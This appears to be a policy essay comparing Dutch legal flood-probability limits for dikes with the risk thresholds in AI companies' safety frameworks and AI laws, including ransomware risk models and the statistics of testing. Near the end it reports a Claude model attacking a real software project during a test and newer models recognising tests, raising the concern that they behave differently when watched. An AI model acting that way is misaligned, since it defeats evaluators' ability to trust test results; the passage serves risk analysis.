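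Even the lower end of the latest range of cost estimates exceeds the roughly €12 billion available. Funding will already fall about €2.5 billion short between 2030 and 2036. The water boards have promised to cover half of that shortfall, and in 2025 the minister left the state's half to the regular budget process.

Progress has also been slow. *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein*, a January 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, reports that 230 of the 1,400 kilometres now meet the standard, about ten years into the programme. That is a little over 20 kilometres a year, and finishing by 2050 would require nearly 50. The Delta Programme planned 887 kilometres for 2025 to 2036, or about 74 a year. Some acceleration is plausible because many projects have spent years in preparation, but tripling the pace seems optimistic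 when costs are rising faster than inflation and projects regularly miss their milestones. The 230 kilometres also include some that managers declared safe without reinforcing them.

The number of people with the guaranteed level of protection is rising slowly too. About 80% of the 9 million people behind the main flood defences had it in 2020, and the Delta Programme expects 82% by 2029. That would still leave about 1.6 million people with a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000.

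Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) nevertheless keeps the government's 2050 deadline for giving everyone behind the dikes basic protection. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that, a week before the programme was published, the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. The increase would have to pay for much besides dikes, including new pumps at IJmuiden and preparations for replacing the Maeslantkering.

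### What follows when a dike misses its limit

The board does not have to rebuild a dike as soon as it fails its assessment, but until it can, the Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport expects it to keep the dike as safe as its means allow. The board can inspect the dike more often, repair the grass or revetment, install instruments to learn how the dike behaves, and prepare sandbags and dike patrols for high water. Where a lock or gate is the weak point, staff can practise closing it. Managers have a continuing duty of care for their defences, so they must do much of this even when a dike passes.

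Enforcement relies mostly on deadlines, public results and access to subsidy. Neither the inspectorate's report nor the minister's letters mention a fine for a manager whose dike does not meet its limit. A fine would make little sense, since the boards tax the residents the dike protects. It would take money from the people at risk and delay the repair.

After a breach, a water authority would have to prove that the dike met its standard or that a statutory exception applied, according to *New flood safety standards and legal considerations*, from All-Risk, a Dutch research programme on the new standards. Otherwise the authority might be liable for the damage under article 6:174 of the Dutch Civil Code. The programme's lawyers think the new rules may increase this liability because they limit the exceptions. It is less clear how a court would treat a breach before 2050 at a dike already waiting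 for reinforcement. The state could also partly compensate victims, but only if the government drew up a regulation for that particular disaster.

Liability is a weak incentive to prevent floods this rare. A board official who leaves a dike with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of flooding, instead of the required 1 in 10,000, has a 96% chance of seeing no flood there in a 40-year career. The regular assessment matters more because it checks whether the dike meets the standard, whether or not a flood occurs.

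### When the probability changes and the dike does not

The Room for the River programme dealt mainly with dikes that were too low. Engineers later learned more about how dikes fail from within, and many of the same dikes turned out to be too weak. Most segments along the Meuse in North Brabant and Gelderland were placed in category D, partly because of this new knowledge and partly because the standards were stricter. Further south, in the Meuse valley, piping contributed to many of the failed assessments.

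The older rule of thumb for piping required the seepage path under a dike to be at least a fixed multiple of the difference in water level. Later experiments led to a formula that accounts for the properties of the sand and is stricter for many dikes. The length effect then tightened the requirement again. A dike could therefore pass one assessment and fail the next without getting weaker.

New knowledge can also lower the calculated probability. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that an old sandy river channel runs under a dike. With the channel, the dike would fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, and without it, 1 in 100,000. Their estimate has to allow for both possibilities:

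0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/9,200

If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000, the dike fails the check. Boreholes will then show whether there is a channel. Nine times out of ten there will be none and the dike will pass easily, but one time in ten the dike will turn out to be far more dangerous than the average suggested.

Experience since 2017 suggests that many estimates of flood probability were too high. Dike managers found some of them higher than their own experience had led them to expect, and the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat partly blames limited models and cautious assumptions. The inspectorate also notes that dikes often prove stronger once engineers refine the calculation. Piping is a likely source of the excess. Slomp points out that the standard piping model does not describe the whole process of failure, and a model that stops before the dike breaches will tend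 to count some harmless leaks as floods. However, the managers' experience is weak evidence about extremes, because few of them have seen a flood with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and they have an interest in judging the dikes they have looked after for years to be strong.

These shifts are awkward for a legal standard. A water board may spend heavily on a weakness that better measurements would have ruled out, and residents may conclude that the experts do not know what they are doing. But the alternative is to keep using a method engineers know is wrong. Repeating the assessment every twelve years limits the damage. In the current round, which runs until the mid-2030s, managers are reassessing every segment with updated tools.

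### Whether a missed standard is still useful

Even if most segments miss their limits and will continue to do so for years, the limits have at least determined where the money goes first. By 2023, the programme already included projects for many of the segments in category D. The limits also let the government estimate how much work remains and what it will cost. Without them, parliament would have no figure against which to check a minister's claim that the dikes are safe. The programme's predecessor has completed 86 of its 87 projects, which shows that such lists can be worked through, if slowly. When the last project is finished, which is expected in 2027 (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the predecessor will have brought 362 kilometres up to the older standards.

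The standards' usefulness depends on the deadline staying credible. A government short of money can meet a standard by building up its dikes or, much more cheaply, by relaxing the standard. The Dutch government now plans to relax several of its standards.

The twelve-yearly review found no reason to change most of the standards but identified 36 segments where a change was worth considering. The January 2026 letter proposes changes such as these:

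| Segment | Current legal limit | Proposed legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two segments along the Waal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Hollandsche IJssel, segment 15-3 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Schiermonnikoog, both segments | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Terschelling, segment 3-1 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |

The minister mainly argues that the old limits relied on poor information. New simulations show that a flood on the Wadden Islands would kill fewer people than experts had assumed in 2017, and the original calculation was very cautious about evacuation. The ministry now expects 65% of people on the Frisian islands to be evacuated. This change alone would allow a flood probability at most about three times higher (1/0.35), even if the old calculation assumed that nobody would get out in time. The new limit for Schiermonnikoog would allow a probability ten times higher, so if individual risk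 determines the standard there, the new flood simulations must account for the rest of the increase.

The letter also argues that unnecessarily strict standards take money away from dikes that urgently need it. On Schiermonnikoog, the new limit would make most of a planned reinforcement unnecessary. This argument fits how the standards were derived, since a limit based on an overestimate of deaths wastes money that could save lives elsewhere. Still, a revision that weakens standards is easier to trust if the same method would also tighten them when the evidence pointed that way, and almost all the changes from this review were relaxations.

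Islanders and regional authorities objected. *Stand van zaken normering primaire keringen*, a June 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, reports that the minister agreed with them that the technical calculation is not up for discussion. The state will instead help each island develop a broader safety plan, including evacuation and shelter. By the end of 2026, the plans should compare the cost of these measures with that of reinforcing the dike, and the government can consider this comparison before it changes the limits in law.

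## The limits that AI companies and laws set now

Dutch law puts a number on flood risk, so the islanders of Schiermonnikoog can object to a proposed limit of 1 in 100 per year. The leading AI companies' frameworks and the main laws on frontier AI contain no comparable figure. They describe dangerous capabilities or specify harm in deaths and dollars, and express the acceptable probability in words such as "significantly" and "material".

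At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments let each company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Only a threshold based on estimates of risk would resemble a Dutch flood standard, and companies did not have to choose one.

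### The case for limiting risk itself

A month after the summit, Koessler and colleagues noted that the three companies with published policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all defined their thresholds by capability. They saw several advantages in limiting risk directly. A risk threshold concerns harm itself, which a capability may never cause. It can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds might allow far more risk in one field than in the other without anyone noticing. And it lets a regulator avoid prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date.

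The other two advantages concern the company's own conduct. A threshold specifies how a risk estimate will affect a decision, so managers cannot commission the estimate and then ignore it. Because the company sets the limit before estimating the risk, it cannot wait for the result and then declare it acceptable.

A company that can't raise its risk limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, to a different assessor, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate. The problem is worse for AI than for dikes because an AI company can release its product if it passes its own test, while a Dutch water board receives a subsidy if its dike fails an assessment.

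Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker can foresee or take responsibility for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other developer could be held accountable. Setting a limit also requires difficult value judgements, but companies already make these implicitly whenever they release a model. The main objection is still that the estimates are unreliable, so crossing a risk threshold might only oblige a company to notify its board or run further tests.

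To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a cause leads to harm. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack with mass casualties. Its analysts think that ten groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. Dividing the limit equally among the ten groups allows the model to add 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success, raising it from 10 to 11 in 100,000. The company would set the capability threshold at the point where tests suggest a larger effect. If safeguards stopped nine of the groups from using the model, the full limit would apply to the tenth, and the model could double that group's chance of success without exceeding the limit.

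In 2024, AI companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be stricter than the risk warrants.

### What the company frameworks contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What an AI system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use one |
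| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop one |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

For each of the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the people concerned will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is the closest the policy comes to limiting a probability, but it does so without defining how large an increase is significant. The threshold for automated research contains numbers. If the normal rate of progress were equivalent to multiplying the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year, doubling that rate would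 mean multiplying them by 81, which is two years' growth in one. These figures measure the pace of research, so someone would still have to estimate how likely that pace is to cause harm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severity more clearly. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to such harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but it sets no figure for what is sufficient.

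The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It describes some of these levels in terms of additional expected harm. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, which is the right concept for a risk threshold, but the framework gives no figure for either.

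xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has a criterion that looks more like a Dutch standard. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. That is a real limit that an outsider could test, but it applies to the model's answers. A 5% answer rate might be harmless if the answers are useless to an attacker, and dangerous if a persistent attacker can ask the same question a hundred times.

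Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%, so the weaknesses extend beyond the lowest-scoring companies. Almost none had defined a quantitative risk tolerance, the equivalent of the Dutch legal limit. The scores depend on the choice of criteria, so they measure how far companies are from nuclear or aviation practice more than how dangerous their models are.

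### What the laws count

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring an explicit limit. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory defines criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk from its model is acceptable, and proceeds with development or release only if the risks meet them. For the main risks, the criteria must be measurable tiers, with at least one beyond what the model has already reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

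However, the signatory must define the tiers by capability, and estimates of risk are optional. "Measurable" therefore applies to the model's abilities, which a company can test, and a company can comply without stating a probability of harm. Two signatories could also accept very different levels of risk. Under the Dutch system, by contrast, the state sets the numerical standard and the water board works out whether the dike meets it.

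American state laws define the harm more precisely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's text.

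| Source | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No number: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No number |

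All four define severity, and they differ greatly. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. The company may therefore judge the same model twice, under two meanings of "catastrophic risk".

The words "foreseeable and material" exclude some remote possibilities but don't specify how likely a risk must be to count. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people is probably material. Whether a 1 in 1,000,000 chance would be is unclear, and a court would most likely decide that only after a disaster. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Like the EU's code, it leaves the hardest part, choosing those thresholds, to the company.

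Dutch law works the other way round, with a loose definition of a flood and an exact yearly probability.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The promise set a vague threshold for the risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what its rivals did.

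A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the language about pausing and divided the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies, mostly maintaining the protections it already has. The other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The stronger measures, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing a model, are in this second part, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them alone.

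Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report, as a second reason, that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

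A water board whose dike is one of several around the same polder faces a similar problem. Strengthening its own stretch does little for the residents if the water can come in through a neighbour's. Dutch law solves this by giving every segment its own standard. Anthropic's argument leads to the same solution, and the company says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund therefore think Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it does. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic sells the models it decides to release, whereas a water board earns nothing by leaving its dike weak.

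Anthropic has replaced the old promise with some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their protection. Both commitments apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

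Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of the change. A pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a published report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk but defends the release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

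Their view of the policy improved as they studied it. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it would break. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some internal models as well as public ones. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

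The defence is convincing about honesty, but release used to depend, at least on paper, on an acceptable level of risk. Now the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the benefits justify the risks. In Dutch flood policy, the limit on individual risk applies even when the benefits outweigh the risks, and the builder of the dike does not make that comparison. Anthropic also issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the Dutch government reviews its standards every twelve years.

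### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Once a company takes account of its rivals, it needs to separate its own contribution to risk from theirs. It can do this by measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. This measure suits harms that exist without AI, such as cybercrime, because holding a developer responsible for all cybercrime would make little sense. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be absolute, not a percentage, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

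It is difficult to choose the baseline for marginal risk, which could be a world without frontier AI, the world with the models already on the market, or the world with the models that rivals are expected to release. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model alone would raise the yearly probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other one. Measured this way, each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together have made the attack five times as likely. If companies may also count models that rivals have not yet released, each can justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that the others will do the same.

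A baseline that moves with every release creates another problem. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and a rule lets each new model add up to 1 in 100,000 to the current probability. A looser rule might let each model raise the current probability by 5%. The table shows the result if every release uses its full allowance.

| Releases | Each adds 1 in 100,000 | Each adds 5% |
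|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 870 |
| 100 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 76 |

Four companies that each released five models a year would reach the last row in five years. Every release would have complied with the rule, even though nobody had decided that a risk of 1 in 910, let alone 1 in 76, was acceptable. The rule would not limit this increase in risk, though the increase would probably be slower in practice, because similar models give attackers some of the same help and defences also improve.

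The remedy is to fix the total first and then divide it. Dutch engineers do this when they split a dike's legal limit among overtopping, piping and the other ways it can fail. For rocket launches, American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which left the total about the same. Nobody has set a total for frontier AI that could be divided among the companies.

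Anthropic's policy partly guards against these problems. Its risk reports must state when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the risk that other developers create. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that the company adds little risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase.

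Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) usefully defines absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this definition, neither company in the example of the two equal models could show that its risk is acceptable by citing the other's model.

### Risk ratings without numbers

The February report rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapon as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". An outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the report did not adequately support the rating for automated research.

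By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had also become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability.

The February rating for weapons was also wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms over eleven months. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but it raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

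Anthropic has not attached probabilities to these words, so readers can't tell how much the risk has changed. If a Dutch dike's flood probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 30,000, it has more than tripled, but a change from "very low" to "low" could mean twice the risk or a hundred times. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for misalignment and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, leaned towards "medium" and observed that the terms have no strict definition. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about what the words mean.

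Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new types of weapon in May. The old version applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team, while the new one applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such teams significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old one concerned weapons far more damaging than that. Still, the timing is awkward, because Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold. The Dutch government also wants to relax some of its flood standards, but residents can see by how much.

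The August report does give some probabilities for new biological weapons. As Mowshowitz summarises them, each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk per attacker of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. With about ten attackers, the risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is Anthropic's range.

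Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, because the first step may already have happened. The February report mentions credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. Even if the figures are right, 1 in 50 per decade is about 1 in 500 per year, which is 60 times the legal limit for the Grebbedijk. Anthropic expects that the event could be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19, but its policy has no figure to compare this probability with.

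## Estimating the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe

Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. If the law set a limit inside that range, nobody could tell whether the company complied. Narrowing the range would take a more detailed risk model. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that most published work on AI risk stops at measuring what an AI system can do, which is only an input to such a model.

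### One ransomware scenario, step by step

The most detailed attempt concerns cybercrime, where estimates can start from existing records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from simple phishing to state espionage. One covers attacks by criminal groups of about ten people on companies with yearly revenue of $10–50 million. The attackers break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

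The model first describes a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. It starts with about 700 affiliates, the crews that use ransomware supplied by others. Murray and colleagues assume that 200 of these are groups of ten, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size. Of the groups that do, they assume that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

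An estimate based on how much work a group can handle gave 150 attempts per group per year. Working back from recorded successes gave 350, and estimating how many attempts a group needs to stay motivated gave 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200. The 350 figure assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own estimate is 6.4%, which would have raised the figure to about 550.

An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, including entry (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining higher access rights (70%) and encrypting the files (80%). No step is less likely to succeed than a coin toss, but multiplying all nine gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, because about 70% of victims pay no ransom. The expected yearly loss is therefore

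10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Scaling these figures up to the whole ransomware business gives ransom payments of about $600 million a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million, so the estimate is reasonably close for a model with so many guesses in it.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems, Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each part of the scenario, estimators judged how the number would change with an AI system that could solve a particular problem and all the easier ones. The table combines their most likely values by multiplying them.

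| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Each change in the middle column is modest, but together they multiply the loss by about two and a half. Evaluators who check one skill at a time against a capability threshold could miss this increase.

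The totals are only illustrations, because multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound when the uncertainty is lopsided. Murray and colleagues therefore drew values at random 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated losses lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold range. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Where the numbers come from

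Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario. They gave their figures separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for every estimate. For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model to play five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

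On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. The table above uses the simulated experts' values, so it may understate the effect of AI. The human answers also had problems. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

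Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI of October 2025, but the estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The estimates also fell because these experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. All nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their protection.

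These models estimate the average loss, which comes mostly from many ordinary attacks, so even a perfect version would not give the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A limit like the Dutch one needs the chance of an extreme event, such as a single incident that does more than $1 billion in damage, the amount in California's SB 53. The ransomware scenario has about 128 successful attacks a year without AI. If 1 in 100,000 of them did that much damage, the yearly probability of such an incident would be about 1 in 800, and if 1 in a million did, it would be about 1 in 8,000. Nobody in the study estimated that share, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

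### Updating an estimate

An estimate made in 2025 soon becomes out of date because both AI and crime change. Jackson, Raman and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected variables, with a probability for each state of each variable. When evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others. Murray and colleagues built their nine models as Bayesian networks.

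Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a whole break-in by itself. An attack would succeed 10% of the time with such a model and 2% of the time otherwise, so the overall chance of success is 3.6%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 10% of other models pass. This raises the chance that it is capable to 69% and the chance of a successful attack to 7.5%. A water board can use the same arithmetic to work out how much the results from a borehole should change its estimate of a dike's flood probability.

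Experts' opinions can enter the network as if they were data. An expert's estimate of a 5% success rate might count as 20 observed attempts, one of them successful. If investigators later record 80 real attempts with nine successes, the combined estimate is 10 in 100, or 10%. The opinion has less influence as evidence arrives. For rare catastrophes, that evidence may never arrive, and the estimate then stays close to the experts' original opinion.

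Jackson and colleagues propose a method but give no overall figure for cyber risk. They accept that a network greatly simplifies reality, needs regular revision and can reproduce errors from its sources, such as security companies that may overstate threats to sell their products. Among other checks, they suggest testing whether a network would have predicted known events. In 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. Later that year, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a group linked to the Chinese state. A network in which these events were nearly impossible would need correcting.

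Nuclear and aerospace engineers use a broader method called probabilistic risk assessment, which follows chains of failures through a whole system and adds up their probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. Because AI has little failure history, assessors choose a broad band, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, instead of a single probability.

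Bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures do, but they make a limit hard to apply. The Grebbedijk's limit of 1 in 30,000 lies inside the band just mentioned, so an assessor who chose that band could not tell whether the dike complied. Uncertainty also grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of successive events. If the highest estimate for each of three steps is ten times the lowest, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest.

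### What testing can show

A company might hope to avoid all this by testing the model until it is clear that failures are rare enough. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p is at most about 3/n

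Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 trials if one fails. This rate is per trial, but the limit is per year. If people gave a model a million dangerous opportunities a year, a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow a failure rate of 1 in 100 billion per opportunity. Showing that the model meets it would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

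The trials must also resemble real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Real attackers search for the requests most likely to work, so a random sample of requests underestimates how often attackers will succeed.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. After a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that newer Claude models attacked less often, but also stated more often that they were in a test. The newer models might behave better in general, or only when they think they are being tested. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves differently in them,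 only 30,000 of 300,000 trials without a failure are evidence of its normal behaviour. The tester can then rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100,000, and usually does not know which trials to discard.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with safety-critical software such as flight control. They conclude that testing an AI system from the outside gives "very low confidence", and that more effort with the same methods cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggest checking the AI's behaviour with a separate, simpler system that engineers can verify more thoroughly.

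Testing an AI and its checker separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. If the AI fails 1 time in 1,000 and the checker misses 1 failure in 100, dangerous failures occur 1 time in 100,000. Testing for those two rates takes about 3,000 failure-free trials of the AI and 300 of the checker. But the calculation assumes that whatever makes the AI fail does not also affect the checker. If the checker misses 1 in 10 of the AI's failures, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence between a main system and its backup.

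### What dike engineers have instead

Dike engineers cannot establish by testing that a probability is low either. A water board would need about 90,000 years without a flood to show from the flood record alone that the Grebbedijk meets its limit of 1 in 30,000 a year, so it relies on physical models of how water and soil behave.

These models let engineers reason about conditions that nobody has observed. Seepage under a dike follows the same laws at an extreme water level as at last winter's level. Engineers can measure the sand, build a trial dike and raise the water until the dike fails. They can then apply the result to another dike with known soil. They are less certain how high the river will rise, because they have to extrapolate from limited records. Even so, they know which quantities matter and roughly how an error in each affects the answer.

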